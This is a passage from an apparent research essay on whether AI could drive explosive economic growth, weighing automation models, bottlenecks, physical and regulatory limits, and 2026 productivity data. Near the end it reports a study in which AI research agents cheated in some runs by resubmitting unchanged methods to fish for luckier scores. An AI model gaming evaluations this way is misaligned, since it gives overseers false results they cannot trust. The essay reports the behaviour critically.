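The 87% figure is fragile, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1. If ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two, machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth. Their estimates have also changed considerably. The January 2026 version put machines' advantage at 5 points or more, and a summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. The task lists also leave out work that did not exist in 1950. If the economy kept creating new tasks that only people could do, machines' share of all tasks rose more slowly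 than these figures suggest. Growth plausibly depended on automating more tasks, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use these results to simulate growth from 2020 onwards. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. They set research difficulty, β, to 3. In one scenario, machines keep improving at the rate measured for private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

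| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

Each scenario has three versions: machines eventually do every task, people keep about 3% of tasks for ever, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past patterns continue, the three versions are almost identical for 75 years. In the fast scenario, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

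The fast scenario began in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual rate in the leading economies. If the whole economy started to behave like the computer industry only now, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s instead. But newer estimates suggest faster growth. Charles Jones's May slides show growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, dates this to 2040. The estimate for the slow scenario hardly changed, from 2.5% growth to 2.6%.

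Jones thinks that growth could become explosive, but only gradually. To show how long automation takes, he cites self-driving cars, which completed a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

The strength of the loop in the model is

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where x is the automation rate, 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own work, and 3% is the growth of total output. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. It is about 2 in the fast scenario and just under 1 in the slow one. With σ at 0.3, Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of 1.75%, barely above the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti measured. With σ at 0.5, the measured rate is already more than enough. The evidence therefore cannot show whether past patterns would eventually lead to an explosion, although either way the acceleration would be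 very slow.

Long-run growth also depends on population growth. If Φ is below 1 and people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, that is 19% a year. If population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s, long before the simulated economy gets near 19%, so the slow scenario probably overstates growth in the distant future.

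### Why Benjamin Jones doubts 30% growth

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* and called 30% growth very unlikely. He and Charles Jones, a different person, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion.

Davidson argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, was possible. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends on a very uncertain figure for ancient growth. If growth was once 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible today. The historical record is reliable evidence only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Jones also stressed how extreme 30% growth would be. It would make people about 700 times as rich after 25 years, while Americans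 today are about 100 times as rich as someone at the edge of starvation.

Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3% growth with the same objection. The precedent is therefore a reason to keep an open mind about 30% growth, but only a weak reason to expect it.

Benjamin Jones's main objection is that growth is held back by "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent, so even huge progress in farming now adds little to growth. Spending has moved to things that improve slowly, such as travel across town, window repairs and treatment for broken limbs.

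He adds that a task can remain a weak link even after machines take it over. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get passengers anywhere faster and may make traffic worse. Faster travel needs a new kind of vehicle, which someone has to invent. This is a problem for any calculation that assumes machines can do unlimited amounts of an automated task. The example is less convincing for travel as a whole, because a passenger can work or sleep during the trip, and a video call can replace some trips.

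Davidson replied that AI could raise output a lot without new infrastructure. It could provide as much expert medical advice, teaching and therapy as people wanted. It could also guide plumbers or factory workers through a job in real time, making people better at the tasks they still did. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this kind of help, because its machines either replace a worker at a task or have no effect on it. Guidance from AI could double what people produce at the weak links, but the guidance would have to keep improving to sustain rapid growth.

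Research can have weak links too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones studies them using the share of research costs that AI could take over. Jones and Tonetti cite the paper for the suggestion that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research.

In the two-task formula with σ = 0.5, research effort would only double if AI did an unlimited amount of the work that accounts for half of research costs. If that work accounted for 90% of costs, research effort would rise tenfold. Because ideas get harder to find, either increase would speed up progress only temporarily. Experiments are an obvious candidate for the work that AI cannot speed up.

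### Can people find ways round a weak link?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas add to one common stock of knowledge, which improves machines at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back. If care for the elderly grew to half of all spending, a method that cut its cost by a tenth would save 5% of the economy's income, while the same percentage cut in the cost of software would save 0.2%.

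This incentive has not been enough so far. Health care and construction have been expensive for decades, despite enormous rewards for making them cheaper. Directed research would change the result only if AI made these problems easier to solve, as Coey expects. He suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, so past estimates of research difficulty may no longer apply.

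Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that grows with investment. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are able to do. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the simulations leave to people for decades. His suggestion to add a separate stock of AI ideas probably matters more, because without one the model cannot represent AI improving its own software and so learning new tasks much faster than machines did in the past.

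Businesses can also reorganise work so that nobody has to do the scarce task. Lifts no longer need an operator, human or robot, because passengers press the buttons. But this works less well when customers want a person to do the task. Charles Jones expects that people may value human art, music and sport. If they spent most of their income on such things, measured growth could be slow even while factories expanded explosively.

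### How fast would automation have to be?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whose model has separate loops for software and chips, also examined elasticities below 1. They found that sufficiently fast automation can outrun the weak links. A simple case shows why. Machines supply as much as anyone wants of the tasks they can do, and people divide their time among the share m that remains. Output per person is then proportional to

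(1/m)^(1/(1−σ))

Each time machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, so the tasks that limit output get more labour. If the share of tasks that people still do, m, falls by x% a year, output per person grows by about x/(1−σ)% a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| σ | Growth at the past automation rate of 1.7% | Growth at the computer industry's rate of 4.2% | Share of remaining tasks to automate each year for 30% growth | Time for human tasks to halve at that pace |
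|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 21% | 2.9 years |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 6.0% | 17% | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 8.4% | 12% | 5.3 years |

At the past rate of automation, the share of tasks left to people halves only about every 41 years. Even the computer industry's rate is far too slow to produce explosive growth at any of these elasticities unless it speeds up.

A few tasks that AI could never do would not rule out explosive growth, but they would limit how long it could last. With σ at 0.3, if machines went from today's 81% of tasks to 97%, leaving people with 3%, output per person would rise about 14-fold, enough for ten years of growth at 30% a year. If people kept 10% of tasks, output per person would rise only 2.5-fold, enough for three and a half years. If they kept 1%, it would rise 67-fold, enough for 16 years. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improved at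 the remaining tasks. These figures assume that people can move freely into the remaining work and that nothing else, such as energy, runs short.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. The formula supports this, because m would then be zero. The disagreement is about when that would happen. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably do some tasks for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

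For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 20 times the past rate. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. But METR mostly tests software work, and the claim that robots will improve in the same way is a forecast. Bayesian Investor thinks that robots' software is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

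So the two camps disagree mainly about the automation rate, which can be measured. Changing σ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the rate needed for 30% growth from 21% to 12%, a much smaller difference than the gap between 1.7% and a third. Jones and Tonetti's measurements stop in 2023 at the latest, so they include almost none of the work that AI agents have taken over since.

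## Would nature, slow experiments or human choices set a lower limit?

Even if AI could do every task, world growth might stay below 30% a year. Factories need land and electricity, drug trials take time, and people may refuse to let AI do some kinds of work. Some of these obstacles would limit how fast the economy can grow, while others would only limit how long fast growth can last. If the world ran out of land only after output had risen 100-fold, for example, explosive growth could still happen, but it would be brief.

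Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Would it prevent explosive growth? | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains from allowing it are enormous |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | The world uses only a small part of what is available |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely | A delay of more than 40 years is hard to justify |
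| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors have been small |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers raise output even without new technology |
| People want goods and services made by people | Very unlikely | This probably applies to 5% to 10% of tasks |
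| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace workers in general |
| The laws of physics limit output | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from those limits |

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, lists three objections as the strongest: regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their users intend.

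### Land, minerals and energy

A fixed input makes each round of investment less productive than the last. If land and minerals earn 5% of income, doubling all other inputs raises output by 93%. If they earn a third, it raises output by only 59%. Better technology can offset this loss as long as fixed inputs earn less than about 32% of income, the same limit as for land in Kremer's model.

Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, but their share could rise. If the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else were 0.5, a share that started at 5% would pass 32% once the other inputs had grown ninefold. Because their share is low today, resources would not stop an acceleration from starting, but they could stop it later.

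Buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 1,000 times as much energy as people use. If output needed built-up land and energy in fixed proportion, the land would last 16 years and the energy 26 at 30% annual growth. At 3% growth, they would last about 140 and 230 years. Nobody would want to build on all habitable land, but using land and energy more efficiently would extend these times.

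*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) also models energy supply and the planet's ability to get rid of waste heat. It takes the growth of demand as given, so it can help estimate when growth would reach these limits, but not how fast the economy could grow before then.

Erdil and Besiroglu also made a rough estimate from history. After farming began, growth sped up about 30-fold before slow population growth held it back. If one new obstacle appears per 30-fold acceleration, there is a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold again. An estimate based on a single obstacle is unreliable, and they put the real chance well below 40% because they could not find a resource scarce enough to be that obstacle.

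*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is the most detailed study of physical inputs. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots did all the work with 2017 production methods, physical output could double about every year. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would hardly slow this growth.

Cheap oil is the exception, because it would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder replies that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, but would have to do so on a much larger scale. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years, which is still growth of about 41% a year.

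These figures assume that robots can do every industrial job and that their owners reinvest nearly everything. If the owners reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months.

### Power stations and chip plants take years to build

Electricity is a bigger problem at the start than later. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Generation therefore grows about 19% a year at first and 41% a year afterwards, so a power shortage could keep economic growth below 30% for several years.

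Much faster expansion seems physically possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that a power sector built from today's solar panels needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. It also describes stripped-down panels, designed to last only a year, that could generate as much energy in about ten days as it takes to make them and their grid. But nobody has built such a system, and it depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale. At 100 terawatts, a little over five times what the world uses now, this design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium.

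Chip plants take years to build, even for the most experienced company. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, says a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, according to the industry site SemiWiki. TSMC is raising its investment from about $40 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. Even so, TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts that chips will stay scarce for about three years. TSMC's second plant in Arizona should start volume production in late 2027, and its second plant in Japan in 2028.

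A delay does not set a maximum growth rate by itself, because companies can build many plants at once. But it does slow the feedback loop, since a plant cannot help to produce the next one until it is finished. Suppose an economy would double every year if new equipment were ready immediately. If all equipment takes D years to build, the growth rate g solves

g·e^(g·D) = 0.69

where 0.69 is the continuous growth rate that doubles output in a year. With a delay of two years, output grows by 41% a year. With a delay of four years, it grows by 29%, just below the threshold.

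Most equipment takes much less time to build than a chip plant. Binder finds that with realistic construction times, the automated economy would still double in well under two years. Chipmakers can also convert existing plants, as TSMC is doing with some of its older production lines.

### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Slow natural processes may limit how fast research can go. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, debated this and other obstacles with Besiroglu. Clancy pointed out that crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress and engineers have to build a rocket before they can see how it fails. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but learning whether it helps patients live longer could still take years.

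Suppose a new drug takes five years to design and five more to test in trials. Even instant design would only halve the total time. Companies could run ten times as many trials at once, and after the first five years ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year. But they could build on earlier results only once every five years. If the whole economy depended on such a cycle, each round would have to multiply output 3.7-fold to sustain growth of 30% a year.

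Besiroglu replied that companies could launch tens or hundreds of different rockets together instead of one a year, design more informative experiments, and replace some tests with simulations. Clancy called these replies speculative. They are more convincing for rockets than for medicine. A medical simulation would have to predict years of changes in a human body, and trials need enough patients.

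But slow experiments only hold back new technology. Binder's economy doubles every year by copying factories that already exist, which requires no research.

### Could governments or the public refuse?

Governments could limit the largest training runs, ban AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or stop companies from training AI on other people's work. Many existing rules would slow AI too. Clancy lists planning permission, drug approval, clearance for autonomous aircraft, and licences for professions from law to plumbing.

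Limits on training would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given system was falling by 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Governments might still control the most capable systems, because these would need far more computing power than older ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu also point to the early Industrial Revolution, when England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. But England was using the technology itself and only trying to keep it from rivals. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison, and Besiroglu accepts that regulation has probably slowed it. In their joint paper, he and Erdil argue that AI is more like nuclear weapons,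 because it offers a military advantage that governments would not want to give up. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but has not stopped it.

Davidson and Binder both argue that a single willing country would be enough for explosive growth. Suppose a country with 1% of world output grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would reach 30% in about 13 years. But that country would need chips, minerals and machinery from other countries, which could refuse to supply them. Governments can also act quickly. Binder notes that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

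An agreement between countries might not be necessary if AI turned out to be dangerous for the companies using it, because each company would then have its own reason to hold back. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and the other tasks were very poor substitutes for them. By their formula, though, output would still rise eightfold, which is enough for eight years of 30% growth. To prevent explosive growth, unreliable AI would therefore also have to slow the automation of the other tasks.

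### Slow adoption by firms

How quickly firms adopt AI could determine whether growth ever becomes explosive, even if the economy ends up the same size either way. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output. Spread evenly over 80 years, that rise would mean growth of 12% a year. For growth to average 30% a year, the rise would have to happen within 35 years.

They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, which is close to that limit. But growth would probably be uneven. If the tasks left to people hold back output, automating the last few has the largest effect, so growth could be slow for decades and then very fast. It would speed up this way only if AI eventually does nearly every task.

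Besiroglu thinks AI will spread faster than earlier machines, which replaced small parts of a process and often required expensive changes to the rest. Binder similarly compares hiring AI workers to hiring skilled people, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. Clancy replies that much of what workers know is not written down, so an AI system might have to learn a job as slowly as an apprentice. The company could then copy it, but someone would still have to adapt it to each workplace.

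### Many small obstacles

If AI can do most or all of what people do, Clancy puts the chance of growth at least ten times the past century's average, lasting a decade or more, at 10% to 20%. Besiroglu puts it at 65%. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than any one obstacle that would be enough to prevent such growth, with one industry short of materials, another short of data and a third waiting for permission. Industries without such problems might grow very quickly, but they would become a small share of the economy, as farming has.

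Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, there may be a good chance that at least one is. If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu give a good reason not to treat the objections as independent. They argue that AI clever enough to get round one obstacle will probably get round others too.

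Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the same reasoning can also support Clancy's view. If AI proved less useful than expected, governments would have less reason to relax their rules and firms would have less reason to reorganise, so several obstacles would get worse at the same time.

Clancy has a deeper doubt about using growth models so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. Besiroglu agrees that this rules out being very confident in explosive growth, but thinks it also rules out being very confident that growth will stay slow. By the end of the debate, he considered any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% reasonable.

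### Can institutions keep up?

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that these models exaggerate the effect of adding workers and machines. When people move from a poor country to the United States, the gap between their wages and American wages immediately shrinks by more than 40%, although their skills have not changed. Hammond concludes that rich countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions.

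The evidence from migrants is less of a problem for explosive growth than it seems. AI workers in the United States would benefit from the same institutions that make migrants there more productive. Migrants also gain access to more equipment, so institutions explain only part of their wage increase.

Hammond's stronger argument is that today's institutions could not survive such rapid change. Growth of 30% a year would mean building so much, so quickly, that governments would probably have to override many property rights and planning rules. Davidson answers that one country could remove these obstacles. This is only partly convincing, because a country that removed those protections might also frighten off the investors it needed.

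Hammond also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that technology improves by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Major inventions such as electricity occasionally increase that amount. Suppose AI made it ten times as large, raising technology growth from 1.3% to 13% a year. Growth would halve within eight years, because the same yearly gain would be a smaller share of a higher level of technology. On this view, AI could accelerate growth dramatically, but a larger acceleration would end sooner. The calculation leaves out growth in the number of AI workers, which could raise output even if technology did not improve.

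### Demand for human work

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also prefer human teachers, carers and judges. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on human work for 5% to 10% of today's tasks, which would still allow output to rise 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This result depends on their guesses about both that share and how easily other goods could replace human services.

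Davidson adds that people's preferences differ, so if one group did not care whether humans or machines did the work, its part of the economy could keep growing. Countries also would not want to spend almost everything on human services, because a rival that spent more on machines could become much more powerful.

A shortage of time may be a harder limit on growth to avoid than a preference for human work. Hammond gives the example of the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he can drive. Even rich people have only 24 hours a day, so at some point more goods add little to their lives. This could limit how long consumption keeps growing, but most of the world is far from that point. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

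### Fast change with modest measured growth

GDP could grow slowly even while technology changed very fast, because statisticians sometimes take years to include new products and GDP mostly leaves out free services such as Wikipedia. These gaps have been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added 0.03 percentage points to annual US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other estimates are in the tenths of a point, which is still far too little to hide growth of 30%.

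They also point out that early GDP estimates are usually close to the later, more complete ones. This is weaker evidence, because both can miss the same new or free goods.

Falling prices are likely to matter more. Suppose factories double their output every year. If people spend 30% of their income on factory goods, this adds 30 percentage points to growth. If the goods become so cheap that people spend only 5% of their income on them, it adds 5 points. The lower figure may be right, since more goods add little to the welfare of people who already have all they want. But GDP would then be a poor guide to military power, energy use or the number of robots, which is why Binder measures physical output.

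Hammond goes further and imagines people who live mostly in virtual worlds, where each could own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity. Measured output might even fall in that case.

### Is 30% impossible because it has never happened?

No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year. Davidson's example of the economist in 1600 shows why the lack of precedent alone cannot rule out such growth, but rapid growth in other settings gives some idea of what is possible.

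China grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, so its economy became more than 30 times as large. This shows that a huge country can build, train and reorganise at three times the world's usual rate for decades. It does not show that 30% annual growth is possible, partly because China could adopt technology that richer countries had already developed. Hammond compares catch-up growth like China's to a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour, and explosive growth to one accelerating from 60 to 600. China is a better precedent for an economy that copies existing factories, as in Binder's calculation, than for one that has to invent everything it builds.

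Davidson also notes that people already run businesses that grow by 30% a year, so managers can cope with that pace. But a fast-growing firm can draw trained workers, supplies and customers from the rest of the economy, while the world as a whole has no such outside source.

Living things grow much faster still. Bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, and some algae every few hours, so no law of physics prevents a complex system from copying itself quickly. But algae cannot make steel or generate electricity. A bacterium also builds its copy from nutrients around it, whereas a chip plant needs thousands of parts from other factories. And bacteria keep up this pace only until their food runs out.

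## Is there any sign yet that growth is speeding up?

By December 2026, AI was solving important research problems and companies were investing heavily in it, but neither output nor productivity was growing unusually fast. The loop works only if AI produces ideas, those ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI. There is good evidence that AI produces ideas, but little so far that those ideas raise output.

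### Open problems in mathematics

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that dozens of open problems were solved in the few months before December 2026, some by AI alone and others by people relying heavily on AI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

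Results like these can be cheap. In early October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total, still far less than a year of a mathematician's time. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than search for exceptions.

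An economy can get more of this kind of research by buying more computing power. But a theorem adds to technology, as growth models use the word, only if someone applies it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, but the gain is so small that Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it soon. Aaronson did expect practical uses to follow once people, or other AI systems, understood the new ideas well enough to build on them.

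### Research that needs experiments

Mathematics may be a poor guide to other research because a computer alone can check a proof, but not a new drug or battery. OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, for 42% of its results.

AI agents have also done well in research with short experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked them to reduce ten faults, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong, in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to plan its next attempt, continuing for up to 48 hours.

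The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen. Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can make many more attempts for the same money than that each attempt is better. The agents were copies of one model, and their methods became slightly less varied as they worked, but their scores kept rising.

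The main reason for caution is that each experiment took only half an hour. Ninety-six fit into 48 hours, but 96 month-long experiments would take eight years if each depended on the last. People also chose the faults and built the tests. Even with good tests, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, sometimes by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Cheating would be harder to catch in research without a reliable test.

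### Output and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Over the three months, the economy grew by about 1.1%. In 2025, the official annual rate was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Because quarterly rates vary this much, one strong quarter is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

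Output per hour of work is a better guide. The table gives figures for American business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |

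Productivity growth has recovered from its slow pace in the 2010s, but only to about its average since 1947. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot explain all of it. Even if AI caused the whole 0.8-percentage-point rise, moving from 3% growth to 30% would take an increase about 34 times as large.

Early estimates can exaggerate the change. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. At the time, forecasters thought GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The official figure is now 0.2%, and this difference alone lowers growth over the course of 2025 by about 0.9 percentage points.

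GDP also rises when companies build data centres, whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. Imports reduce this effect. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips, the project adds only $40 million to American GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the recent AI spending went on imported goods, so it added less to GDP than the headline investment figures.

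TFP leaves out the effect of extra equipment, so it is a better guide to whether AI is improving methods. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows twelve possible signs of AI-driven growth, reports no break in TFP growth. There is no sign of an industrial take-off either. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour fell by 0.1% in American manufacturing and rose by 5.0% in companies outside finance. The second figure is high, but the gain has not yet shown up in the economy as a whole. World output is still growing at roughly 3% a year.

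AI could be very useful without raising the growth rate. Over the past 150 years, Americans adopted electric light, antibiotics, computers and the internet, yet income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist, discussing Charles Jones's work, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to maintain that pace. Some of AI's contribution may likewise replace gains that older technologies no longer provide.

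### Where the money for more AI comes from

Spending on AI is growing much faster than output. In the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment, which includes computers, rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, fast enough that it would double in a little over two years. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) gives 9.6% for software and 7.5% for research and development. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown even faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, partly because each new generation of chips can do more computation.

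In the feedback loop, higher output leads to more spending on AI, but at present this spending is rising mostly because companies are devoting a larger share of output to it. If that share had stayed constant, equipment spending would have grown by about 4%, in line with GDP. If this spending were 2% of GDP and kept growing by 37% a year while GDP grew by 3%, it would reach a fifth of GDP in eight years, so it cannot grow this fast for long unless GDP also grows faster.

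Some of the spending also displaces other investment. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building, but Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

AI workers can restore the loop only if they replace people rather than just help them. The Stanford lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) looks for signs of replacement in the payrolls of 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% in the least exposed. The gap is much larger for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations. These young workers have done worse in jobs where users hand whole tasks to AI, but not in jobs where users mostly work alongside it.

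This looks like the beginning of automation, but workers that young made up only 7.4% of the sample. The cause is also in dispute. A study of Denmark found the same pattern by age, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked how an approaching growth explosion would show up in ordinary economic statistics. If machines can easily replace workers, a growing share of income should go to the owners of machines, computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital, and productivity growth should speed up. His 2017 draft applied six such tests to American data and defined the "singularity" as the point when growth passes 20% a year.

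| Test | Result in 2017 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, with estimates near 1 | Too hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent rates |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Still rising |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Stanford lab dropped this test |
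| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes | Still rising |
| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth | No | No regular data |

The lab dropped the fourth test because AI could either raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. The ratio might rise at first, if companies built a lot of AI equipment before it increased output much, but it would fall once machines did most of the work, because each unit of capital would then produce more.

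Nordhaus used a simulation to estimate how far away 20% growth was. In it, the number of workers stays constant, machines improve by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for about 70 years before it takes off. It passes 20% when capital earns about 80% of income. In the real economy, capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

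Nearly a decade of AI progress has hardly changed that date. Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining share, 47.3%, would reach 80% in about 2096 if it kept rising at the same rate. However, it would rise faster if AI began to replace workers quickly. Nordhaus also warns that some of the past rise may reflect housing or measurement errors.

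The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps three of these tests and adds others. It simulates how each series would probably have behaved without a new trend. A series gets a mild rating if it is now above 80% of the simulations, and a strong one if it is above 95%.

| Evidence of transformation, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
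| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
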